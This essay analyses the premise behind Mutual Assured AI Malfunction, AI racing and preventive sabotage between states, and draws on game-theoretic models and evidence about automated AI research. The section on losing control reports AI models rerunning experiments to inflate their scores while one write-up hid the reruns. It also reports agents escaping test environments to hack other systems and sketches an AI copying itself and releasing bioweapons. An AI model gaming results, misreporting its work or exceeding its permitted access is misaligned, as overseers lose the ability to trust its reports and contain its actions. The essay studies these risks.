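# Threatened by a rival's success or failure: the premise behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

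## The claim that a rival's superintelligence project endangers you either way

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build very powerful AI. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI expects them to sabotage the attempt, which gives it a reason not to try. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the idea in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

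*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a strategy for governments in the years when someone might build superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The strategy combines deterrence between the great powers (MAIM), controls to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and measures to keep a country's economy and armed forces competitive.

The MAIM paper also argues against trying to win the race to superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), the post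 that announced the paper, called such a project ill-advised because rival states would easily find its data centres and sabotage them. According to the paper's central premise, rivals would go that far because the project would endanger them whether it succeeded or failed.

### The terms

A *strategic monopoly* is an advantage so large that it cancels rivals' nuclear deterrents and leaves them at one state's mercy. Hendrycks concedes that this is a high bar, since it probably means defeating mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The paper uses "subnuclear dominance" for a lesser advantage, in which a state gains the upper hand in every contest below the nuclear threshold while its rivals' nuclear deterrents still work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make a similar distinction in *AI Deterrence Is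 Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They describe many traditional military asymmetries as "costly but bearable" and argue that sole access to superintelligence would be different because it would probably let one state dominate its rivals completely.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which humans, including the system's builders, can no longer direct or stop a powerful AI system.

*Intelligence recursion* is fully autonomous AI research, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from the AI-assisted research that companies do now. They consider it the most plausible route to dominance and one plausible route to loss of control. Research at machine speed could put one state far ahead of the others, and it would leave humans little oversight of what the AIs were designing.

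Recursion matters because it affects the *capability gap*, or how much more one state's AI can do than another's. A six-month lead may mean very little when progress is slow but a great deal when AIs are doing the research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because Chinese systems might remain nearly as good.

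A *maiming attack* is any act that disables or degrades a rival's AI project, from covert tampering with a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. It is preventive, since states disrupt the project because of what it might produce, before the rival has done any harm. MAD, despite its similar name, rests on retaliation after an attack.

### Two strengths of the same claim

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in the executive summary, which Hendrycks reproduced in the announcement, that a "race for AI-enabled dominance endangers all states." They argue that a racing state puts every state's security at risk if it loses control of its AI, and directly threatens the survival of its peers if it succeeds and keeps control. In either event, they write, other states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The chapter on MAIM describes the same two outcomes but concludes more strongly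 that states "will act" against projects that threaten them.

Hardly anyone would dispute the "may". Some chance of sabotage can deter if it is large enough, but "may" doesn't specify how large. "Will act" is a forecast of how governments will behave under extreme risk, and needs a different kind of evidence. The wording in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* falls in between: rivals "would likely threaten or employ preventive sabotage". The paper's abstract makes the boldest claim, that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers.

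### The argument in seven steps

Written out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. If a rival's project produces superintelligence, the rival either keeps control of it or loses control.
2. If the rival keeps control, it can threaten the survival of other states.
3. If the rival loses control, the system threatens everyone's survival.
4. So the project threatens other states whichever way it turns out.
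5. States act against threats to their survival.
6. States are able to sabotage AI projects.
7. So the prospect of sabotage will deter bids for AI dominance.

Steps 1 to 4 form a constructive dilemma, an argument in which one of two things must happen and both lead to the same result. This form is valid, so anyone who rejects step 4 must also reject at least one of the first three steps.

The first of two objections to this argument concerns the word "control". If losing control means failing to keep it completely, step 1 is trivially true, but losing control then includes minor and temporary lapses, and step 3 is not plausible for all of them. If losing control means something catastrophic, step 3 is much easier to defend, but step 1 no longer covers every case, because a state might keep partial control of a system that does limited damage.

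The second is "survival". A superintelligent rival could end a state's independence or remove its government from power, while an uncontrolled AI could kill its population. For the first kind of outcome, IAPS counts China as near-totally disempowered if the Communist Party has fallen *or* if the country is no longer a great power, and losing great-power status is far less severe than extinction. The dilemma still holds if "threat to survival" covers all of these outcomes, but a government might well risk nuclear war to avoid one of them and not another.

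Steps 5 to 7 do not follow from the dilemma. Step 5 is a theory of how states behave. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, observe that MAIM can be read as assuming a form of defensive realism, the school of international relations that holds that states put survival and security first. Even on that theory, a state will sabotage a rival only if it believes it is in danger and considers sabotage less dangerous than waiting. Step 4 concerns the danger, not whether the state believes in it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either condition would be met. They expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks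 harmless. But they add that either country might risk war if the other's AIs were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

Step 6 concerns whether sabotage would work, which is a question about data centres, cyberattacks and missiles. Step 7 is the further claim that the threat of effective sabotage would make sabotage unnecessary, which also depends on the choices of the state building the AI. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* makes this explicit in a reconstruction with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. China must prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States must prefer slowing its own AI development to war with China. Without the second preference, the United States would go ahead with its project even if China's threat were sincere.

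### Why the "either way" form persuades

Nobody knows how likely the builders of a superintelligence are to lose control of it, and much of the debate over AI risk depends on that probability. The dilemma lets a rival government put a minimum on its own risk without knowing it. Let *p* be the chance that the builder loses control of a finished system, *a* the chance of disaster for the rival if the builder keeps control, and *b* the chance of disaster for the rival if the builder loses it. The rival's total risk is then (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. This is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. If, for illustration, *a* is 30% and *b* is 60%, the rival's risk is between 30% and 60% whatever *p* is.

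The argument is less useful to a close ally of the builder, which might put *a* at 2%. Its minimum risk is then 2%, and whether it should worry depends almost entirely on *p*, so it still has to estimate that number. The "either way" claim therefore has its full force only for states that would fear the builder's success as well as its failure. The calculation also assumes that the superintelligence gets built. A project with a one-in-ten chance of getting that far poses a tenth of the risk.

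A second attraction is that reassurance addresses only half of the worry. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be comforted by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Even if Russia believed the promise, it would be worthless if the Americans lost control of the system, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned about a recursion. Better safety engineering makes loss of control less likely, but that makes it more likely that the rival will face a superintelligence that obeys somebody else.

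Governments that disagree about AI can also accept the argument. One commenter on Hendrycks's announcement saw it as a selling point that a country only has to believe superintelligence is possible, not that the control problem is real. That is true for an adversary, though such a country is relying on step 2 alone. Wildeford and Delaney's four-point summary of MAIM also relies on domination alone, and their article brings up loss of control only later. Their objection that superintelligence might not bring world domination can seriously weaken this version of the argument. It is less damaging to the full dilemma, because the threat from loss of control remains.

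### Forerunners

The older half of the premise, that a rival's *success* can justify striking first, dates from the start of the nuclear age. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, wanted the West to exploit the monopoly before it ended. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite Russell as an advocate of preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, but Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examined more than a dozen of his public statements and found no call for an unconditional attack. From 1945 to 1947 Russell argued publicly that the West should threaten war unless the Soviets accepted international control, and that they would probably accept. By May 1948 he was gloomier in private, and wrote in a letter that the Russians would not yield without war.

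*Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, by Lackey, maintains the blunter reading that Russell called for preventive war. Russell's answer in a 1959 BBC interview gives this some support. Asked about having advocated preventive war against communism, he said, as The Spectator (1996) quotes it, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." Perkins is more convincing about the early public statements. On Perkins's reading, Russell is a closer forerunner of MAIM than the paper suggests, because the aim was to make a threat that would bring the other side under international control without a war. Perkins notes that Russell also acknowledged the difficulty with such threats in the 1959 interview, remarking that you cannot threaten "unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

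The American government faced a similar choice over China. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about action to stop the Chinese nuclear programme, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. This episode is better evidence that a threatened state "may" act than that it "will act", because the United States held back even though its rival was much weaker. Neither this case nor Russell's includes the second half of the dilemma, since no one thought that a Chinese or Soviet bomb might escape its makers' control and endanger the whole world.

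The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both dangers in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Counter considerations on AI arms races* credits the book with coining "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. The book also discusses at length the danger that a superintelligence will pursue goals its makers never intended. Rendall and colleagues also cite it for the argument that states have attacked preventively when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, and that an intelligence explosion would give them a motive to do so again.

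The closest precursor to this claim is *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024), which appeared three months before MAIM. It argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing also make racing dangerous. Anyone who wants the United States to race must believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if China and Russia understand it too, they would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres and chip factories before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways this might be avoided, and find none satisfactory. The rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely at such a scale. Or the rivals might hold back because they expect to win themselves,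 but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman add that the two halves of the dilemma are connected. A system strong enough to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it. And to give one state that kind of lead, capabilities would probably have to improve very fast, which is when control is hardest to keep. So the more a government believes step 2, the more reason it has to believe step 3. They take no position on the absolute likelihood of losing control. They start from much the same premises as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, but conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence and verify that nobody does.

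### A forecast or a recommendation

One can read MAIM as a forecast that states will behave this way, or as advice that they should keep their AI projects open to sabotage so that nobody can break away. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs the two. A reader who commented on Hendrycks's announcement made the same complaint more sharply, saying that the paper kept presenting hoped-for outcomes as inevitable, as though it were meant to be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

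Someone writing as one of the paper's authors replied in the comments below Wildeford and Delaney's article and conceded that the paper "could have been clearer". On this account, the descriptive claim is that, at present, frontier AI needs huge concentrations of computing power, which other states can watch and cripple, and that states have an incentive to do so when a rival opens a large capability gap or seems likely to lose control. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as conditions change, for instance if developers need less centralised computing or start to harden their data centres. States might agree to keep their computing centralised, disclose where it is and what it is doing, and leave it unfortified.

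Separating the two claims helps, but it exposes a gap between them. A state that wants above all to survive has a reason to sabotage its rivals' projects, and the same reason to protect its own. Steps 1 to 6 give it no reason to leave its data centres exposed. To do that, it must also believe that it would itself be safer if every state left its projects exposed than if every state protected its own. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States might prefer to harden its facilities and promise massive retaliation.

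Hendrycks and Khoja, writing six months after the paper, are more careful on this point. They argue that states will have the impulse to sabotage regardless, and that this impulse could become MAIM given "the right set of stabilizing measures". In that version, step 7 is a goal that governments would have to work for rather than a prediction, and they could fail to reach it even if every earlier step is true.

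## Whether success and failure would each threaten other states

### From superintelligence to dominance

A state that built a superintelligence and kept control of it would threaten others mainly through what the system could invent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all military research. Machines would take over the work of scientists and weapons engineers, and might in time produce "superweapons". Some of these, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure all at once, would bring only subnuclear dominance. Others would undermine nuclear deterrence, which is a weaker nuclear power's main protection against a stronger one.

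Missile submarines and mobile launchers would survive a surprise attack because the enemy can't find them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent", locate the launchers, and use elaborate deceptions to hide the attacker's intentions. It might also design a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. These capabilities would work best together, since a defence too weak to stop a full salvo might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

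The political scientist James Fearon expects this last step to fail. He argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that AI would have to provide either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy the submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of components would have to work on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the probability of success. The defender can also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

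Missile defence looks even harder to him. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and even a perfect missile shield would not stop a smuggled bomb or one already placed on the seabed. Wealth alone would not help much either. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

This is a strong argument against a strategic monopoly but a weaker one against subnuclear dominance. Fearon accepts that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's command systems could greatly help conventional operations, at least in the short run. Countermeasures also take time, and a state might not have them ready if its rival pulled ahead within months. The rival, however, would also need time to manufacture whatever its AI had designed. Some countermeasures would preserve deterrence but make the world more dangerous than it is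 now, such as nuclear powers hiding bombs in each other's countries.

A deeper objection is that humans can't know the limits of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about whether it could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we may assume any capability the laws of physics permit, there is nothing left to discuss, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on superintelligence everywhere. That is a good reason to limit the assumptions in a debate, but it doesn't reduce a government's uncertainty. The RAND volume's editors add that fear of a disarming strike could move a state to act even if the strike were technically infeasible.

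### How far ahead one state could get

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any state would get far enough ahead to dominate. In April 2025 they put China about six months behind the United States. They thought China could very likely steal an American model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They also expected that a rival could harden its nuclear systems and so keep a credible deterrent without leading in AI. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were still some months behind the best American ones. That comparison leaves out the stronger models that the leading laboratories have not released.

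In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr questions whether there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make products. In fields such as biology, cause and effect may be too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. A state would then see its rival's advantages arrive one by one, with time to respond to each. He allows that a single profound threshold, if one appeared, could change this.

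Hendrycks and Khoja think the start of an intelligence recursion is such a threshold. The first country to reach it could expand its research effort enough to turn a lead of a few months into a leap to superintelligence. The reply posted below Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that states would have less reason to attack if the gap were sure to stay small. It also counts stealing a model as a kind of maiming attack, because theft narrows the gap.

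When research speeds up, a lead of the same number of months represents more progress, even if the follower doesn't slow down. Suppose the follower stays exactly six months behind on the same path. If research runs twice as fast as before, those six months contain a year of progress at the old pace, and if it runs ten times as fast, they contain five years. The small gap of 2025 is therefore poor evidence about the gap during a recursion, and the important question is how close anyone is to starting one.

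### Evidence on automated research

AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same investigation that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

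In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation, which is that Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost as OpenAI about a year later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Nobody credited AI coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor only in late 2025.

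A similar dispute concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had released for 13 models. The figures measured log-perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that OpenAI was catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with computing power to spare.

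Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of the capability gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things.

A more direct test is whether AI can do a whole research project by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that neither had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Two newer models that had probably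 seen the paper in training still did not fully solve the task. Even so, Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and judge that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

Nobody has yet achieved recursion in the paper's sense, which requires research without people. AISI's *Technical primer*, a November 2026 introduction from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. But people are doing less and less of the other work. The Decoder reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller model on its own, from a fairly vague prompt. It also reported that in June Anthropic put the human share of decisions about research direction in single digits, but stressed that full self-improvement had not been achieved.

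On this evidence, Mazarr is right that progress is uneven, since models that write most of a laboratory's code can fail at a complete research project. There is less support for his expectation that it will be slow. Doubling the pace of progress makes a six-month lead more valuable, but probably not enough for the leader to overwhelm a nuclear power. To do that, the leader would need something closer to the recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, and would still have to overcome the countermeasures that Fearon discusses.

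### Losing control

The failure half of the premise relies even more heavily on the recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which together would do the work of a million researchers. The paper assumes only a tenfold speedup in overall progress, which leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks such as scarce chips and slow experiments but would still fit ten years of AI development into one.

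To keep control at that pace, people would have to control the first step, but according to the paper, the safeguards on current systems are only partly reliable. Developers also can't test the later stages at full scale without risking disaster, and a serious mistake might be irreversible. The paper concludes that in a "full-throttle" recursion, losing control is "highly likely and the default".

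That argument rests on engineering difficulty, and nobody has measured the probability. It applies to a recursion started at full speed with present safeguards, and much less to a slower one that stops for human review. Researchers are divided. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year that found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

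Recent evidence gives some support to the worry about the first step. In Epoch's experiment, both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, though their transcripts show they recognised that this would falsely inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the reruns. Epoch's staff caught this by checking the work by hand, which would be much harder with thousands of AI researchers working at machine speed. Some AI builders share the concern. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid" recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given the uncertainties about alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend).

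If the builder lost control of an AI, the harm would probably spread to other countries. An AI can copy itself to any computer it can break into. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that spreads through scattered data centres, steals money to pay for larger projects, and eventually uses hacked robots to release biological weapons. The details are speculative, but the steps use networks and pathogens, which cross borders easily. Nuclear deterrence offers no obvious protection, because an AI with copies in many countries has no capital city or population to threaten. Fearon's argument that deterrence is durable therefore hardly applies to the claim that failure would threaten other states, and he notes that he has no considered view on AI systems that act as threats in their own right.

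AI agents have already made small escapes. In December 2026 Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg story, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. One incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations into that incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when pursuing a reward.

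These incidents show that a developer's failure to contain its agents can harm organisations that had no part in the test. They also make it harder to assume that a laboratory will contain much stronger systems. But the agents were far from superintelligent, and the damage came nowhere near threatening any state's survival. OpenAI later investigated and published a technical report. Losing control of an AI that nobody could stop would be a different kind of event, and these incidents don't show how likely it is.

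### Outcomes that the dilemma omits

The incidents are examples of a contained loss of control, in which an AI escapes its limits for a while and does damage that people can repair. Mazarr expects more of these, and thinks a buildup of serious but separate harms is more likely than one sudden catastrophe. Such cases lower the average harm from a loss of control, but they don't remove the worst case, and containment should become harder as systems become more capable. A rival can take less comfort from the escapes so far if the next one involves a far stronger system than if it involves a similar one.

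A project can also stall. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes a diagram of possible results of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. In one, the United States outpaces China and keeps control of a recursion but gets neither a superintelligence nor a superweapon, and global power shifts little. The paper's chapter on MAIM also allows for this outcome, since it says that a rival that keeps control threatens survival if "the AI is powerful". This third possibility is harmless in itself. The trouble in the diagram comes from China's reaction, which is to treat the attempt as a severe escalation even though it failed. A government that must decide before the result is known can only reduce its estimate of the danger to reflect the chance of a stall.

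The remaining case is a leader that succeeds, keeps control and behaves well. The United States set a partial precedent when it did not use its early atomic monopoly to subjugate the Soviet Union. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they show restraint in using new capabilities, so that neither expects the other to use them for conquest. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

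Hendrycks and Khoja, citing Russia as an example, doubt that promises would help at all. They have a point, because a promise binds only the government that makes it, and the advantage might outlast that government by decades. Stalin built his own bomb rather than rely on American restraint. Fearon raises a related worry that no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own leaders with powers this great.

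Sharing reassures rivals more when it happens early. If the leader gives its rivals comparable systems during development, it has no large capability gap to exploit, so its success threatens them much less. A promise to share the profits later leaves the gap in place and depends on the leader's goodwill. Neither kind of sharing makes loss of control less likely, and early sharing could make it more likely by giving more actors dangerous systems.

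The dilemma remains after accounting for these omissions, but it can be much smaller. In the earlier illustration, a rival faced a 30% chance of disaster if the builder kept control and 60% if it lost control, so its risk was at least 30% either way. Suppose that the prospect of restraint, along with Fearon's countermeasures, cuts the first figure to 10%, that containment cuts the second to 20%, and that the project has an even chance of stalling. The rival's risk is then between 5% and 10%. It still faces at least a 5% risk however likely the builder is to lose control, but that minimum is a sixth of the earlier one.

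## What the premise gives states reason to do: sabotage, race or hold back

A state that accepts the premise can sabotage the rival's project, try to finish its own first, or hold back and get the rival to do the same. Governments that agree about the danger can still disagree about which option is best, because that depends on each option's drawbacks and how much of the danger it removes.

### When sabotage is worth the cost

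The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let *p* now stand for the chance that a rival's project reaches superintelligence, and *m* for the chance that the rival then loses control of it. *M* is the harm a state would suffer from domination by the rival, and *D* is the harm it would suffer if the rival lost control. The state's expected loss is

*p*[(1 − *m*)*M* + *mD*]

If the state considers both outcomes equally bad, with *M* = *D* = 100, its expected loss is 100*p* whatever the value of *m*. This is the strictest version of the "either way" argument. A state that could tolerate domination might set *M* at 20 instead. If it also puts *m* at 10%, its expected loss is only 28*p*.

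Suppose a state can also sabotage the project. Sabotage stops it with probability *q* and does the state an expected harm of *c*. Sabotage is worthwhile if *q* times the expected loss from the project is greater than *c*. For example, *q* might be 0.4 and *c* might be 10, which could represent a 10% risk of a war that would do the state 100 units of harm.

| The state's view | *p* | Expected loss | Loss averted by sabotage | Worth a cost of 10? |
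|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination is as bad as lost control | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| Domination is a fifth as bad, and *m* = 0.1 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.6 | No |
| Domination is as bad as lost control | 0.2 | 20 | 8 | No |

The state in the third row accepts the dilemma in full but has no reason to attack, because it expects the project to fail. That would change once *p* passed 25%. For the state in the second row, the decision depends on *m*. Sabotage is worthwhile only if the state puts the chance of lost control above 37.5%, so it has to make an estimate that the "either way" argument seemed to make unnecessary. The method of attack also matters, because covert tampering that worked just as often but lowered the attacker's payoff by only 2 would be worthwhile in all three rows.

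These sums hold only if successful sabotage ends the danger, but more often it would only delay it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that "postpones" superintelligence, and they don't intend it to last for decades. If the rival rebuilds, the saboteur has gained only what it can do with the extra time, such as catching up, protecting its nuclear forces or negotiating. For sabotage to be worthwhile in the first row, the delay would have to remove more than half of the danger that a permanent stop would remove. The state could attack again, but it would incur *c* each time, against a rival that had learnt from the last attack. Delay could even increase *m*, if the rival cut its safety work to make up for lost time.

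Other policies change other parts of the formula. An agreement to hold back lowers *p* without risking a war, if the rival keeps to it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win or slow the race. This would mainly lower *M*. A state that races hopes to escape domination by finishing first, but it adds the risk of losing control of its own AI.

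### Why fear of catastrophe may not stop a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that that last risk may not discourage racing. In the model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to match people at most or all cognitive tasks. Tan assumes that AGI would go well beyond that and let its first owner dominate everyone else.

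The first state to deploy is the leader, and it pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the system does what its makers intend. The two states then divide a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − π the system is misaligned, and each state suffers ruin at a cost of *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

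A state deploys as soon as it would rather lead than follow. Ruin harms the leader and the follower equally, so the term (1 − π)*D* appears in both payoffs and cancels when the state compares them. Leading becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds the racing threshold, *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], which doesn't contain *D*.

The break-even threshold, the prize above which deploying is better than getting nothing, is [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. With *S* = 0, *I* = 1 and π = 0.8, it rises from 3.75 when *D* is 10 to 26.25 when *D* is 100, while the racing threshold stays at 1.25 however bad the ruin is. If the prize lies between the two thresholds, states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the prize is 10 and *D* is 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower expects to lose 20. Both would lose nothing if neither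 deployed, but they deploy because each would rather lose 13 as the leader than 20 as the follower.

The racing threshold still depends on the likelihood of ruin, though not on its size. A state wins no prize if its system is misaligned, so if π falls to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 2.5.

If each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, the advantage of leading grows by *D* times the difference between the two values of π. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". If a state puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, and *D* is 100, the premium is 10. The investment cost is only 1, so fear of catastrophe would lead the state to deploy even if the prize were worthless. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

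On this model, a limited AI disaster wouldn't slow the race just by making states more afraid. Tan thinks it would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the leader share the prize. With *D* at 100 and the other numbers as before, the leader would have to give the follower about 49% of the prize for states to wait as long as their joint interest requires, which is a large concession for a state that expects to win.

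The result depends heavily on the assumption in Tan's model that a state can only deploy first or watch its rival deploy, with no way to stop it. MAIM adds the option of sabotage. A state that deploys faces the full risk of ruin, whereas one that sabotages its rival with success rate *q* faces only 1 − *q* of it, so the ruin term no longer cancels and a larger *D* favours sabotage. If sabotage works 40% of the time and lowers the state's payoff by 2, and *D* is 100, a state should deploy only for a prize above 8.75, compared with 1.25 before. This calculation assumes that nobody sabotages the state's own system. If the rival could do so equally well, the risk of ruin would be the same on both sides of the comparison and would cancel again.

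The option to sabotage doesn't guarantee a stable peace either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes it in a model of the United States and China. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but when they play the game once, they sabotage each other. Preemptive strikes and AI-designed "wonder weapons" make the rivalry even less stable. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment.

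### When restraint is stable

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits can expect to survive, so the full harm of ruin is a reason not to strike first. Whether competition over AI is more like the race Tan describes or the standoff depends on what a state expects its rival to do if the state waits.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models states that have not yet committed themselves. Each chooses either a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One state is certain to reach AGI first and gets *A*, while the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of coming first. A state that keeps to the normal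 pace while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the shared harm.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so that the gain is 16. If the shared cost is 10, each state does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the study's title. If the shared cost is 30, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, getting 60 instead of 46. But a state that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating, getting 30 instead of 14. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, and the problem is trust. Katzke and Futerman likewise call the race a trust dilemma.

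The 30-against-14 comparison reproduces Tan's result. Once the rival has accelerated, a state suffers the shared loss whatever it does, so that loss does not affect its choice. The two models give different results because Tan assumes the race is already under way, while Abraham and colleagues let both states avoid the loss by never starting.

In a repeated version of the game, Abraham and colleagues treat restraint as a slower, safer route to AGI, which one of the states still reaches. They find restraint easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and normal-paced development brings large benefits in the meantime. That gives governments a reason to seek agreement early. Governments would also need ways to detect cheating, since a state that suspects its rival of accelerating will accelerate too.

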